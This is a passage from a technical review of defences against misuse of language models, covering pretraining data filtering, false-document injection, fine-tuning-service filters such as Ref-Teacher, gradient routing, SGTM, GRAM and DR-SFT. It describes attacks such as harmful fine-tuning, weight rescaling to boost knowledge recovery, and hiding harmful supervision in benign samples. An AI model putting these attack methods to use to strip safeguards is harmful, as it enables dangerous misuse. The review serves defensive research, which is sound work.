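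Even the most resistant of their models lost its resistance after 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, 0.01% of its pretraining total. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were still below the baseline after 305 million. The two experiments differ in model size and subject, but the choice of measure may matter more. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, whereas answering a hard virology question requires specific facts. A claim that a model resists a certain number of tokens is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

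### An attempt to add false documents

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a second layer of defence, which worsened results on some tests. They reasoned that if a lack of knowledge protects a model, false beliefs might protect it more. Anthropic researchers had already changed a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the biology papers in two ways. One version swapped technical terms and numbers for wrong ones that a non-expert would not notice. The other replaced the dangerous content with garbled school-level cell biology. These documents were then mixed into the annealing stage of strongly filtered models.

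During fine-tuning attacks, the resulting models seemed to improve slightly more slowly on multiple-choice questions. In the other tests, the false documents did not help and often raised the filtered models' biology scores. In the notation of the four-arm comparison, HFD was sometimes higher than HF.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better from the answer options, even though false statements should not teach a model true ones. They also suspect that the documents did not contain a consistent set of false beliefs for the model to learn, because Claude rewrote each paper separately. For example, two documents might give the same virus different false properties. A more carefully written set of documents might work, but this attempt shows that a second layer of defence needs its own test even when its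 logic seems sound.

### Why filtering may work for knowledge but not for tendencies

Two other groups had less success with filtering. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on text filtered to remove toxic or otherwise harmful content, then gave them safety training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both groups found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered models with the same kind of safety training. Both groups suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

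O'Brien and colleagues think this explanation applies to tendencies but not to knowledge. A model that has never seen the facts about a virus cannot easily work them out, but it needs no particular facts to comply with a request. It learns to be helpful from an enormous amount of harmless text, and fine-tuning only has to extend this to harmful requests. This would explain why the 2023 attack by Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples.

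The experiment used two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from Maini and colleagues, one pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text and one on unfiltered data. Each was tested under four conditions: no further defence, circuit breaking, circuit breaking plus latent adversarial training, and an adaptation of the false-document method that trained the model to give plausible but useless answers to harmful requests. The attack fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, for five passes and about 1,200 steps. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to 250 new requests on whether the model tried to comply and how well the answer would work.

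Versions of the filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better on average than versions of the unfiltered one, and they were much more vulnerable to few-shot prompts. Circuit breaking was effective, unlike the useless-answer defence. The comparison included all four arms for compliance, and the filter added little to the combination.

The contrast with the biology results fits the hypothesis, but other differences between the experiments could also explain it. The chat models were a quarter of the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, had been through instruction fine-tuning, faced a much shorter attack and were scored differently. A cleaner experiment would filter virology out of one corpus and harmful compliance out of another, then train models of the same size on each and give them the same later training and attacks.

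Other studies give some support to the knowledge half of the hypothesis. O'Brien and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who trained smaller models on filtered data by distillation (teaching one model to imitate another) and reached similar conclusions about durable ignorance. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the question to models trained on protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at modelling viral proteins, without harming performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models.

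If the hypothesis is right, the filter provides most of the lasting protection for dangerous knowledge, and circuit breaking protects against attacks through the prompt. For harmful compliance, a developer would have to rely mostly on post-training safeguards, which fine-tuning removes easily.

### A follow-up on the released models

O'Brien and colleagues published their models, including versions with circuit breaking, so other researchers can attack them without paying for pretraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes one such test, on the unfiltered model and the strongly filtered one. Before fine-tuning, the experimenters applied a gauge transform, which alters a model's weights without changing its outputs. A number α sets the size of the alteration, and α = 1 leaves the weights unchanged.

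After the attack, the filtered model's biology accuracy was 8.7 percentage points higher with α = 8 than with α = 1. The unfiltered model's accuracy was 17.3 points lower with α = 1/24 than with α = 1. The same attack recovered very different amounts of knowledge even though the transform left each model's knowledge unchanged.

An attacker could therefore rescale a filtered model's weights first and get more out of the same fine-tuning run. A developer could also make an unfiltered model look resistant to a fixed attack without removing any knowledge, though an attacker who knew about the change could presumably reverse it. This makes resistance through 10,000 steps of one attack an optimistic figure, and anyone who compares four arms should tune the attack separately for each. The result covers only one family of changes to two models, so it doesn't show that filtering fails.

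### Developers' models and the missing arms

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025, and before the release it also ran a fine-tuning stress test to see what an attacker could do to the model.

Outsiders could learn little from developers' reports about how the layers combine. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the developers that had reported filtering by then said how they filtered, how much they removed or exactly how this affected the model's abilities. OpenAI described its fine-tuning attacks as extensive but did not say how many examples or steps they used. Without a measured effect of the filter, those reports could not include a four-arm comparison. Developers have commercial and legal reasons to keep these details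 private, and a full comparison would require them to pretrain a second model on text they consider dangerous.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists data curation, tamper-resistant training and realistic tests of tampering among the unsolved problems for models with public weights.

Public research includes some four-arm comparisons. *Deep Ignorance* has two, one measuring biology knowledge and the other measuring compliance in the chat models. The biology comparison is spread across several charts and covers prompts, disturbed activations and fine-tuning, but its open-book chart has no circuit-breaking-only result. *DETER* has a third comparison, on its smallest model. None of the three varies how much harmful text the filter misses, so they can't show whether the second layer makes up for those misses.

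The released models would allow a first test of that. One of them was trained with a much more lenient filter, which used a classifier threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.0105 and removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. O'Brien and colleagues leave this model out of their table of filter results. An experimenter could add circuit breaking to this model and to the strongly filtered one, then run the same attacks on both, with and without circuit breaking. If circuit breaking removed a larger share of the harm from the leniently filtered model, that would be the first direct evidence that it compensates for what a corpus filter lets through.

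## Filtered user data combined with defended fine-tuning

A provider can run a four-arm comparison with far less compute than a developer who has to pretrain two models, because each arm needs only a short fine-tuning job. In *Refusal-Feature-guided Teacher for Safe Finetuning via Data Filtering and Alignment Distillation*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) proposed Ref-Teacher, which combines a filter with a training-time defence. Their 2026 revision, *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, also includes results for seven other defences with and without a filter, which gives all four arms for each.

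### How Ref-Teacher works

The teacher is a copy of the base model that the provider trains once, before any customer uploads data. It learns to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones. An extra penalty makes its activations on the two kinds of prompt easy to tell apart:

*λ* ( |1 − cos(*f*(*x*ₕ), *R*)| + |1 + cos(*f*(*x*ₛ), *R*)| )

Here *f* is the teacher's activations on the last token of a prompt at one chosen layer, *x*ₕ is a harmful prompt, *x*ₛ is a safe prompt, and *R* is the refusal direction the filter uses. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the penalty pulls harmful prompts towards *R* and pushes safe ones away from it. *R* shifts during the teacher's training, so the provider recalculates it along the way from the latest 30 harmful and 30 safe prompts.

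The activations of the untrained Llama 3 8B correctly classified 82.4% of 1,000 new prompts from BeaverTails and Alpaca, half of which were harmful. Meta's safety-trained version reached 94.4%, and the teacher reached 99.8%.

When a customer uploads data, the provider freezes the teacher and computes a weight for each example:

*ω*(*x*) = 0 if cos(*f*(*x*), *R*) > *τ*, and 1 otherwise

In outline, the loss for the fine-tuning job is then

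average of *ω*(*x*) *ℓ*(*x*, *y*) over the upload + *α* · *D*

The first term is the ordinary loss *ℓ* on the customer's answers *y*, with flagged examples removed. *D* measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's on the provider's safety data. Minimising *D* is a form of distillation. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a single written refusal because they cover every token it might have used next. The main experiments use equal numbers of safety and uploaded examples, with *α* set to 0.1.

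Ref-Teacher fine-tunes the base model, whereas most providers would start from a model that has already had safety training. The base model gives harmful answers to 74.6% of the test prompts, so fine-tuning has to teach it to refuse harmful requests as well as to do the customer's task. Ham and colleagues argue that the base model learns the task more easily because safety training has not shifted its weights.

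### Seven defences with and without a filter

For the other defences, Ham and colleagues used a different filter, a version of Llama Guard 3 that they tuned on BeaverTails and Alpaca. They describe its accuracy as comparable to the teacher's. The hardest upload contained 1,000 examples, half harmful and half school mathematics. The table shows harmful scores on Llama 3 8B for ordinary fine-tuning of a safety-trained model and for three of the defences. The benchmark is HF × HD / H0.

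| Defence | No filter | With filter | Benchmark for the pair | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 1.5 | – | 38.1 |
| Lisa | 49.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 33.9 |
| Booster | 75.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 42.8 |
| Antidote | 65.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 41.4 |

Lisa with the filter does slightly better than the filter alone but misses the product benchmark. Booster with the filter does no better than the filter alone but meets the benchmark, which is lenient here because Booster alone did slightly worse than no defence. Antidote with the filter does better than the filter alone and meets the benchmark.

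These verdicts are weakly supported, because the filtered scores differ by at most four harmful answers in 1,000. If a model's true rate of harmful answers were 1.5%, the standard error from sampling 1,000 prompts would be about 0.4 percentage points. Variation between training runs can be larger. When a tenth of the uploaded data was harmful, the filter alone scored 1.9 ± 0.2 in one table and 3.4 ± 2.8 in another for what appears to be the same experiment.

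The filter also cannot lower the scores below a certain level. When the upload contained no harmful examples at all, the filter-only model scored 1.8, slightly more than the 1.5 it scored when half the upload was harmful. Harmful examples that got past the filter therefore probably did not cause the remaining harmful answers. This left the second layer almost no surviving harm to act on, and the product benchmark, which assumes that harm can fall to zero, may have required reductions that were not possible.

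Almost no harmful data survived the filter because BeaverTails supplied both the filter's training data and the attack. The test prompts came from it too, though Ham and colleagues used separate subsets for their own teacher, the attack and the test. The judge model, Beaver-Dam-7B, also came from the BeaverTails project. In the mathematics uploads, Ref-Teacher caught every harmful prompt, and a guard filter that did equally well would have left none of the 500 harmful prompts in the hardest upload. The experiment is good evidence that a filter matched to the attack can provide nearly all the protection. Finding out whether a defence helps when the filter is less well matched would take a survivor test.

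Results on other models are similar. On Gemma 2 9B, when a tenth of the upload was harmful, the filter alone scored 1.3 and all seven pairs scored between 1.0 and 1.7. On Qwen2 7B, the filter alone scored 1.7, Lisa with the filter 1.3 and Booster with the filter 2.1.

With harm so low, a provider might instead choose a defence for its effect on the customer's task. In the hardest upload, adding Booster to the filter raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while adding Vaccine cut it to 11.0%. Filtering can also lower accuracy. When the customer's task was to classify news articles, it did so for ordinary fine-tuning and for all seven defences, by 2.1 points with Booster and 22.4 with Antidote. The guard may have mistaken articles about war and crime for harmful prompts. This loss is not inevitable, since Ref-Teacher wrongly flagged only 0.14% of the news examples.

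Harder test prompts might reveal clearer differences between the filtered models. Ham and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on GCG and AutoDAN attack prompts. Lisa's harmful score rose from 5.3 on ordinary prompts to 52.0 on GCG prompts and 41.5 on AutoDAN prompts, while Ref-Teacher's rose from 0.5 to 6.0 and 0.9. But the other defences in this test had no filter, so we can't tell whether Ref-Teacher's advantage came from filtering or from the way it trained the model.

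### Larger uploads

The best evidence for combining the filter with a training-time defence comes from the largest upload, which had 2,500 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 63.2 without the filter and 4.4 with it, leaving more harm for a second layer to remove than the smaller uploads did. The table below adds two defences, RepNoise and LDIFS. RepNoise trains a model, before fine-tuning, to turn its activations on harmful text into noise. LDIFS penalises changes in the model's activations during fine-tuning.

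| Defence | Defence alone | With filter | Benchmark for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 68.1 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Vaccine | 40.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Booster | 59.3 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| LDIFS | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| SafeInstruct | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Lisa | 11.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Antidote | 37.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Combining the filter with a defence left less harm than either alone for every defence except RepNoise. The pairs with Vaccine, Booster and Antidote also beat the product benchmark. Adding Booster to the filter prevented a further 24 harmful answers per 1,000, and the reported spread between runs was only 0.2 points for the filter alone and 0.1 for the pair. The pairs with SafeInstruct and Lisa missed their benchmarks, which are lower than any score in the table, so a floor of about 1 on the scores would explain the misses.

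It is less clear what these defences protected the model from. If surviving examples had caused the score of 4.4, the hardest upload should have scored at least as high, because it had 500 harmful examples rather than 250, but it scored 1.5. The upload that scored 4.4 also had 2,250 mathematics examples instead of 500, so the longer training on ordinary data may have undone some of the model's safety training. Fine-tuning on 2,500 harmless examples would test this explanation, but the published experiments with no harmful data used only 1,000.

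### When filtering raised the harmful score

The results changed sharply when the customer's ordinary data consisted of general instructions from AlpacaEval, a public test of how well models follow instructions. A tenth of the upload was again harmful.

| Defence | Harmful score, no filter | Harmful score, with filter | Task score, no filter | Task score, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 46.5 | 32.7 | 67.9 |
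| RepNoise | 45.4 | 41.1 | 29.3 | 66.2 |
| Vaccine | 55.8 | 57.3 | 14.4 | 39.0 |
| Booster | 29.4 | 57.9 | 34.0 | 65.7 |
| LDIFS | 5.7 | 3.1 | 33.7 | 44.0 |
| SafeInstruct | 33.0 | 4.9 | 59.0 | 64.1 |
| Lisa | 10.1 | 8.6 | 29.6 | 61.2 |
| Antidote | 8.7 | 24.0 | 14.7 | 69.2 |

Filtering nearly doubled the harmful score for ordinary fine-tuning and for Booster, but cut it from 33.0 to 4.9 for SafeInstruct. It also lowered the score for LDIFS and Lisa, the other two defences that act during fine-tuning. Among the remaining methods, it lowered the score only for RepNoise, and only slightly.

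Removing harmful examples should not make a model more harmful, and Ham and colleagues do not isolate why the filtered models were. The filtered models may have learned the customer's task more fully. Training on general instructions teaches a model to comply, and Qi and colleagues had already found that this alone can weaken refusals. SafeInstruct and Lisa would counteract this by training on refusals in the same fine-tuning job, and LDIFS by keeping the model's activations close to their starting values. Booster and Vaccine are applied before the job begins, so they could not adjust to this effect.

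The filter may also have removed harmless examples that helped to preserve the model's safety training. Ref-Teacher flagged 23% of the harmless AlpacaEval prompts, and if the guard filter made similar mistakes, it probably removed the harmless examples closest to harmful subjects. Some of these may have had cautious answers, and without them the rest of the upload would have taught compliance more consistently.

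Neither explanation easily accounts for the task scores. The score for ordinary fine-tuning rose from 32.7 to 67.9, a surprisingly large gain from removing a tenth of the data and some harmless prompts. The filtered and unfiltered models may have differed in some other way, such as how long they were trained or how the task was scored. Ham and colleagues used unusual settings for this dataset, with 100 passes over 700 prompts, compared with 20 passes for the other tasks. If those settings changed between the two sets of runs, the filter may not have caused the change in harm.

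Chance could also explain the 23-point change, since the AlpacaEval results have no error bars, unlike those for the other three tasks. The change is far too large to come from the choice of test prompts, but training runs can vary widely. On the largest mathematics upload, for example, Antidote's score without a filter had a spread of 15.4 points.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by fine-tuning two models for the same number of steps, one on all the harmless AlpacaEval examples and the other on only those the filter doesn't flag. If both models became more harmful, the likely cause would be training on ordinary instructions. If only the second did, the likely cause would be the filter's removal of harmless examples.

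The same column shows a weakness in the product benchmark. For Booster, the benchmark is 46.5 × 29.4 / 23.7, or 57.7, and the pair scored 57.9. The pair almost meets the benchmark even though it is the worst of the four arms, because each layer alone increased harm. The benchmark is useful only when both layers reduce harm by themselves.

SafeInstruct departs from its benchmark in the other direction, with a result of 4.9 against a prediction of 64.7. Each layer alone did worse than no protection, but the two together removed most of the harm. This could happen if the refusals were too few to outweigh the harmful examples and the ordinary instructions together, but enough once the filter had removed the harmful examples. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

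Readers should also avoid the averages printed beside these results, because some don't match the individual scores. For ordinary fine-tuning without the filter, the printed averages over the four tasks are 20.4 for harm and 49.9 for accuracy, but the individual results average 27.9 and about 62.5. The averages for the filtered row, 12.8 and 69.8, are correct. Filtering therefore appears to raise accuracy by 20 points, when the gain calculated from the individual results is about seven. In the comparison of models, the printed average harmful score for Antidote without a filter is 1.5, although its three scores are 12.9, 5.9 and 4.5.

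### What distillation adds

Ham and colleagues also tested their own method with its two parts switched on and off:

| Distillation | Filter | Harmful score | Accuracy on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 2.0 | 47.9 |
| On | Off | 2.2 | 46.2 |
| Off | On | 0.6 | 46.5 |
| On | On | 0.5 | 49.0 |

With the filter on, distillation prevents one more harmful answer in 1,000, which is no measurable gain in safety. Without the filter, it does not reduce harm. The case for distillation therefore rests on accuracy, which it raises from 46.5% to 49.0% with the filter but lowers by 1.7 points without it.

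All four rows appear to include safety data, which is the main training-time defence, so the first row is not a true no-defence arm. A base model that starts with a harmful score of 74.6 could hardly reach 2.0 without training on safety data, so the version without distillation presumably still learns from written refusals. To measure the safety data's contribution, an experimenter would need to remove it too.

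Safety data alone is less effective when more of the upload is harmful. When half the upload was harmful, the version without the teacher scored 7.3 and the full method scored 0.9. Given the results in the table, filtering probably accounts for most of that difference, but there is no filter-only result at that harmful share.

The accuracy gain is also uncertain. The table has no error bars, and Ham and colleagues picked the full method's settings by comparing the same two scores. When they varied the filter's threshold from 0 to 0.9, accuracy ranged from 46.2% to 49.0% with no clear trend. They chose the setting with the best result, so some of the full method's lead over versions whose settings were not tuned may be luck. Repeated runs of the full method averaged 49.0%, so that figure is sound, but the 46.5% for filtering alone has no published repeats.

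They also get the effect of the threshold backwards. They warn that a low threshold would let harmful prompts through, but under their rule a lower threshold flags more prompts. A provider that raised the threshold in response would let more harmful examples into training.

In one experiment, Ham and colleagues used a filter that probably missed some harmful examples. They replaced their specially trained teacher with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had caught 95.2% of harmful prompts in the earlier check. At that rate, it would pass about five of the 100 harmful examples in an upload. They used this teacher to fine-tune the same Instruct model, which then had a harmful score of 13.9. They attribute the limited improvement to the teacher's weaker classification. However, the Instruct model had scored 18.7 before any fine-tuning, so many of those harmful answers may not have come from the examples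 the filter missed.

### Other designs

Hu and colleagues used filters that left much more harm than the tuned guard did, so their set-up is better suited to testing a second layer. Their main experiments did not test both layers together, but the product benchmark predicts the result from the separate results for Llama Guard and SafeInstruct. The predicted attack success rate for the pair is about 7% on the openly harmful LATharm data and about 6% on the obedient-agent data.

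Even if the pair achieved both figures, it would do slightly worse than GradShield, which left 1% on each set. On a third set of harmful data, milder conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming research, SafeInstruct alone reduced the rate from 16% to 0%, so adding a filter could not lower it further.

OpenAI's moderation tool would give an even harder test, because so much harm survived its filtering. Hu and colleagues mixed LATharm examples with five different customer tasks. After filtering with the moderation tool, the attack success rate was 52% for mathematics, 75% for dialogue summaries, 87% for news articles, and 91% and 98% for two sets of science questions. Without protection, it was between 96% and 99% for all five. The harmful examples came from the same source each time, so the ordinary data may strongly affect how much damage the remaining harmful examples do. These are single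 figures from 100 test questions, but they are a good reason to run a four-arm comparison on more than one task.

Antibody, the defence from Nguyen and colleagues, gives each example a fractional weight instead of filtering examples out, and recalculates the weights with the model being trained. Ref-Teacher filters with a frozen teacher, which in effect gives each example a weight of 0 or 1.

Ref-Teacher's hard cut-off discards flagged examples entirely, including harmless ones flagged by mistake. Under Antibody, the model can still learn something from harmless examples that look suspicious, but harmful examples also keep some influence. Antibody may also become less accurate at distinguishing the two during fine-tuning if harmful training erodes the model's tendency to refuse. Ref-Teacher avoids this decline because its teacher is frozen.

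Combining a filter with Antibody could be worthwhile because Antibody weights each example relative to the rest of its batch. Suppose a batch of eight contains one harmful example that scores 2 below the other seven. Its share of the total weight falls from 12.5% to about 1.9%. If all eight are harmful and score the same, each keeps its 12.5% share, and the weighting gives no protection. A filter makes such batches much rarer by removing most harmful examples first.

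Nguyen and colleagues use no separate filter and apply their weighting to the whole upload. To test whether the weighting adds anything to a filter with a hard cut-off, an experimenter would run the filter alone, the weighting alone and both together on the same upload, starting from the same safety-trained model. A fair test would also match the amount of harmless data each arm effectively uses, because a filter that discards a fifth of the customer's examples shortens training as well as removing harmful examples.

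## Training methods built for an imperfect filter

In most of Ham and colleagues' tests, the filter left little for the second layer to do. Other researchers assume that a filter will miss some harmful data and design the training method accordingly. Gradient routing, a pretraining method, confines what a model learns from flagged data to one part of the network, which the developer later deletes. The hope is that the model will also store what it learns from harmful data the filter misses in that part. DR-SFT, a method for fine-tuning services, limits the influence of individual tokens, so it can act on harmful text inside an otherwise ordinary example.

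### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. A mask value of 1 lets a gradient through and 0 blocks it, so the developer decides which part of the network learns from which data. The mask does not affect how the model makes its predictions.

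To remove a subject from a language model, they use three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On flagged text, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then fine-tune briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

They tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The target stories were those that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, which made up 20% of the data. They labelled only some of these and treated the rest as ordinary. Whenever labels were missing, routing removed more of the target knowledge than deleting the labelled stories did, even after they retrained the models on 64 target stories. When every target story was labelled, deletion was the most robust to retraining. Routing also made the model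 worse at ordinary stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption. Training on labelled stories gives the extra neurons features that are useful for similar text. These neurons are also active on unlabelled target stories, where they reduce the model's prediction error and so leave the other neurons less to learn. Results from a rival method, DEMix, support this account. DEMix sends each example through either a target module or an ordinary one, so unlabelled target stories never reach the target module. Deleting that module removed the target knowledge only when every target story had a label.

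Routing can also affect text it is not applied to. In a model of 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". They then deleted the reserved neurons, repaired the model and retrained it on two virology documents, which is a very weak attack. Its loss (prediction error) on virology text was still 0.182 above the original, compared with 0.032 on general web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation lowered the virology figure only to 0.171.

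### Selective gradient masking

Selective gradient masking, or SGTM, is a later version of gradient routing by Shilov and colleagues. It reserves part of every block of the network instead of adding neurons to a few layers. The developer sorts the training data into three groups and treats each differently:

| Training data | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as the target subject | All | Reserved weights only |
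| Confidently judged ordinary | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Everything else, including missed target data | All | All |

For flagged data, the developer computes the gradients as usual, then sets them to zero for every weight outside the reserved part. Training on data confidently classified as ordinary teaches the rest of the model to work without the reserved part. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

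Cloud and colleagues' version instead blocks gradients as they pass back through the network's activations. This also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers and still lets flagged data update some weights that the developer keeps. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, SGTM removed more of the target knowledge than Cloud and colleagues' version and did less damage to the model's other knowledge.

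### Hiding labels at random

Shilov and colleagues also tested SGTM in their experiment with English and Spanish stories. The model had 64 million parameters and trained on 1.2 billion tokens. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons for Spanish. They then hid the labels of a chosen share of the Spanish stories. The filtered model trained on these unlabelled stories as ordinary data, while SGTM put them in the "everything else" group.

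At every non-zero share of missed Spanish tested, the SGTM model had a higher loss on Spanish than the filtered model, so it had learned less of the language. It was also worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish missed, its English loss was about the same as the filtered model's 80% of the way through training. But at equal English loss, the SGTM model still had the higher Spanish loss, so a general decline in quality does not explain the result.

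They also estimated how much Spanish the SGTM model had in effect learned from. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, and found the amount that gave the same Spanish loss. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the SGTM model was equivalent to an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens:

965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.7%

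Shilov and colleagues call this ratio leakage, but this section calls it the exposure ratio to avoid confusion with a filter's leakage rate. Filtering has an exposure ratio of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. For the 64-million-parameter model, SGTM's ratio stayed between 0.5% and 2% when the filter missed up to 40% of the Spanish text. Shilov and colleagues also tested models of 8, 18 and 34 million parameters, and the ratio fell as model size increased.

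If that trend continued, SGTM would help with the problem that larger models may learn more from the same few missed documents. But the largest model in the SGTM tests has less than a hundredth of the parameters of those in *Deep Ignorance*. The larger models in the SGTM tests also trained on more data, so size alone may not explain the trend.

The exposure ratios may also be too low. Deleting part of a network can make it assign extremely small probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model retains some ability in Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other comparisons by training one adjustment per token after the deletion, but not when they calculated the exposure ratios.

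A further test varied false alarms as well as misses. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering at nearly every setting except perfect recall, and its advantage was largest when the labels caught 40% to 80% of the Spanish. It reduced English performance most when recall was high and false alarms were rare. A developer with an accurate filter would therefore lose the most general performance by using SGTM and would gain less from it than a developer with a mediocre filter.

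To look for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues turned off the masks in a trained SGTM model and measured how strongly each story would change the weights. Spanish stories produced much larger updates to the reserved weights than English ones did, as expected if absorption occurs. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, though they did not test this.

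### Real classifier errors on Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Wikipedia's own topic classifier gave each article one topic label. Articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, but articles with other labels could also contain some biology.

The experiments compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The models trained on filtered data took as many training steps as the others, so they processed more of the remaining text.

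The table converts each model's loss into computation. A figure of 95% means an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with 95% less computation than its full training run. High figures are good for biology and bad for the other subjects. A negative figure means the model reached a lower loss than the unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
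| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology while keeping much more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. The same pattern held when the target was military history and warfare.

Shilov and colleagues put the loss of general knowledge, relative to a model with no protection, at 6% of training computation in some parts of their paper and 5% in others. A developer who chooses SGTM over the weak filter gives up more, because the weakly filtered model did better than the unprotected one. By the figures in the table, the SGTM model's general knowledge corresponds to about 14% less computation than the weakly filtered model's (0.95 / 1.10 = 0.86).

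They then fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of the unfiltered model. The attack needed this much biology text:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM withstood the attack seven times as long as the unlearning method RMU, but no longer than the strict filter and only 8% longer than the weak one. That small lead disappeared when Shilov and colleagues attacked a less fully trained version of the weakly filtered model, whose general knowledge matched SGTM's. The SGTM model's biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that part of the removal was superficial. SGTM's advantage is therefore mostly in how little biology the model knows on release, and much less in how long it withstands an attacker with the weights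 and plenty of biology text.

### Why SGTM is not simply a second layer

A corpus filter uses its labels to delete documents, while SGTM uses the same labels to decide which weights each document updates. If a developer deletes every flagged document first, the reserved weights have nothing to train on and absorption cannot begin. The useful comparison is therefore between deleting the flagged documents and training on them with SGTM, and the product benchmark for a pair of layers does not apply.

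A developer could combine the two uses by deleting the documents that the filter classifies as harmful with high confidence and routing the uncertain ones. This might reduce the damage from false alarms, since the model could still learn from harmless documents that share features with harmful ones. But it would remove the clearest examples, which may be what makes the reserved part specialise. Shilov and colleagues did not test this design.

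A post-training safeguard can add protection beyond what routing provides. In the forest-story experiment, Cloud and colleagues applied RMU to a routed model, and the combination resisted retraining better than either method alone. They reported results for the combination only when every target story was labelled, so the experiment doesn't show whether RMU also helps with unlabelled target stories.

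Routing suits models with released weights because the developer can delete the reserved part before publication. Shilov and colleagues expect the resulting model, like a filtered one, to be vulnerable when someone puts the missing information in the prompt.

### Routing in larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method called GRAM on an 800-million-parameter model. GRAM adds a small module for each restricted subject, in this case virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch a module on for trusted users and off for everyone else.

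In one experiment with GRAM, only half of the training data had labels, and the unlabelled data updated the whole network, including every module. With the modules switched off, the GRAM model predicted text on the restricted subjects about as well as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through its training. A model trained on data filtered with the same labels did about as well as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through. GRAM was clearly better than filtering, but 60% of normal training on a dangerous subject still gives a model a lot of knowledge about it. GRAM isolates knowledge less strictly than SGTM, because labelled text on a restricted subject also updated the shared weights about half the time in this experiment.

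Roland and colleagues also trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. Those models were trained with complete labels, so they don't test how GRAM handles missed data. The only evidence that routing handles missed data better as models grow is still the series from 8 to 64 million parameters. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later instruction or safety training would weaken the separation between modules.

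### Harmful text inside ordinary examples

An attacker using a fine-tuning service can embed harmful questions and answers in otherwise ordinary training examples. Guard models block these examples less often than they block the same harmful material on its own. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called Dual-Reference SFT (DR-SFT). It gives each token its own weight, so the model can learn from the ordinary part of an example while mostly ignoring the harmful part.

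The provider needs two frozen reference models. One is an ordinary safety-trained model. The other is a copy that the provider has made unsafe by fine-tuning it on 2,500 harmful examples. The two assign similar probabilities to harmless text, but the unsafe model assigns much higher probabilities to harmful answers. DR-SFT minimises the average over examples of

−Σₜ (1/*β*) log *σ*(*β*(*r*ₚ − *η* *r*ₙ))

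where *r*ₚ = log(*π*/*π*ₚ) and *r*ₙ = log(*π*/*π*ₙ). Here *π*, *π*ₚ and *π*ₙ are the probabilities that the model in training, the safe reference and the unsafe reference give to token *t*. The function *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The control value *η* is

*η* = 1 − 4 · min(*σ*(log *π*ₚ − log *π*ₙ), 0.5)

It is −1 when the token is at least as likely under the safe reference as under the unsafe one, and approaches 1 when the token is likely only under the unsafe reference.

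An and colleagues set *β* to 0.001, and at so small a value the method becomes much simpler than the formula suggests. Each token's ordinary fine-tuning gradient is multiplied by approximately

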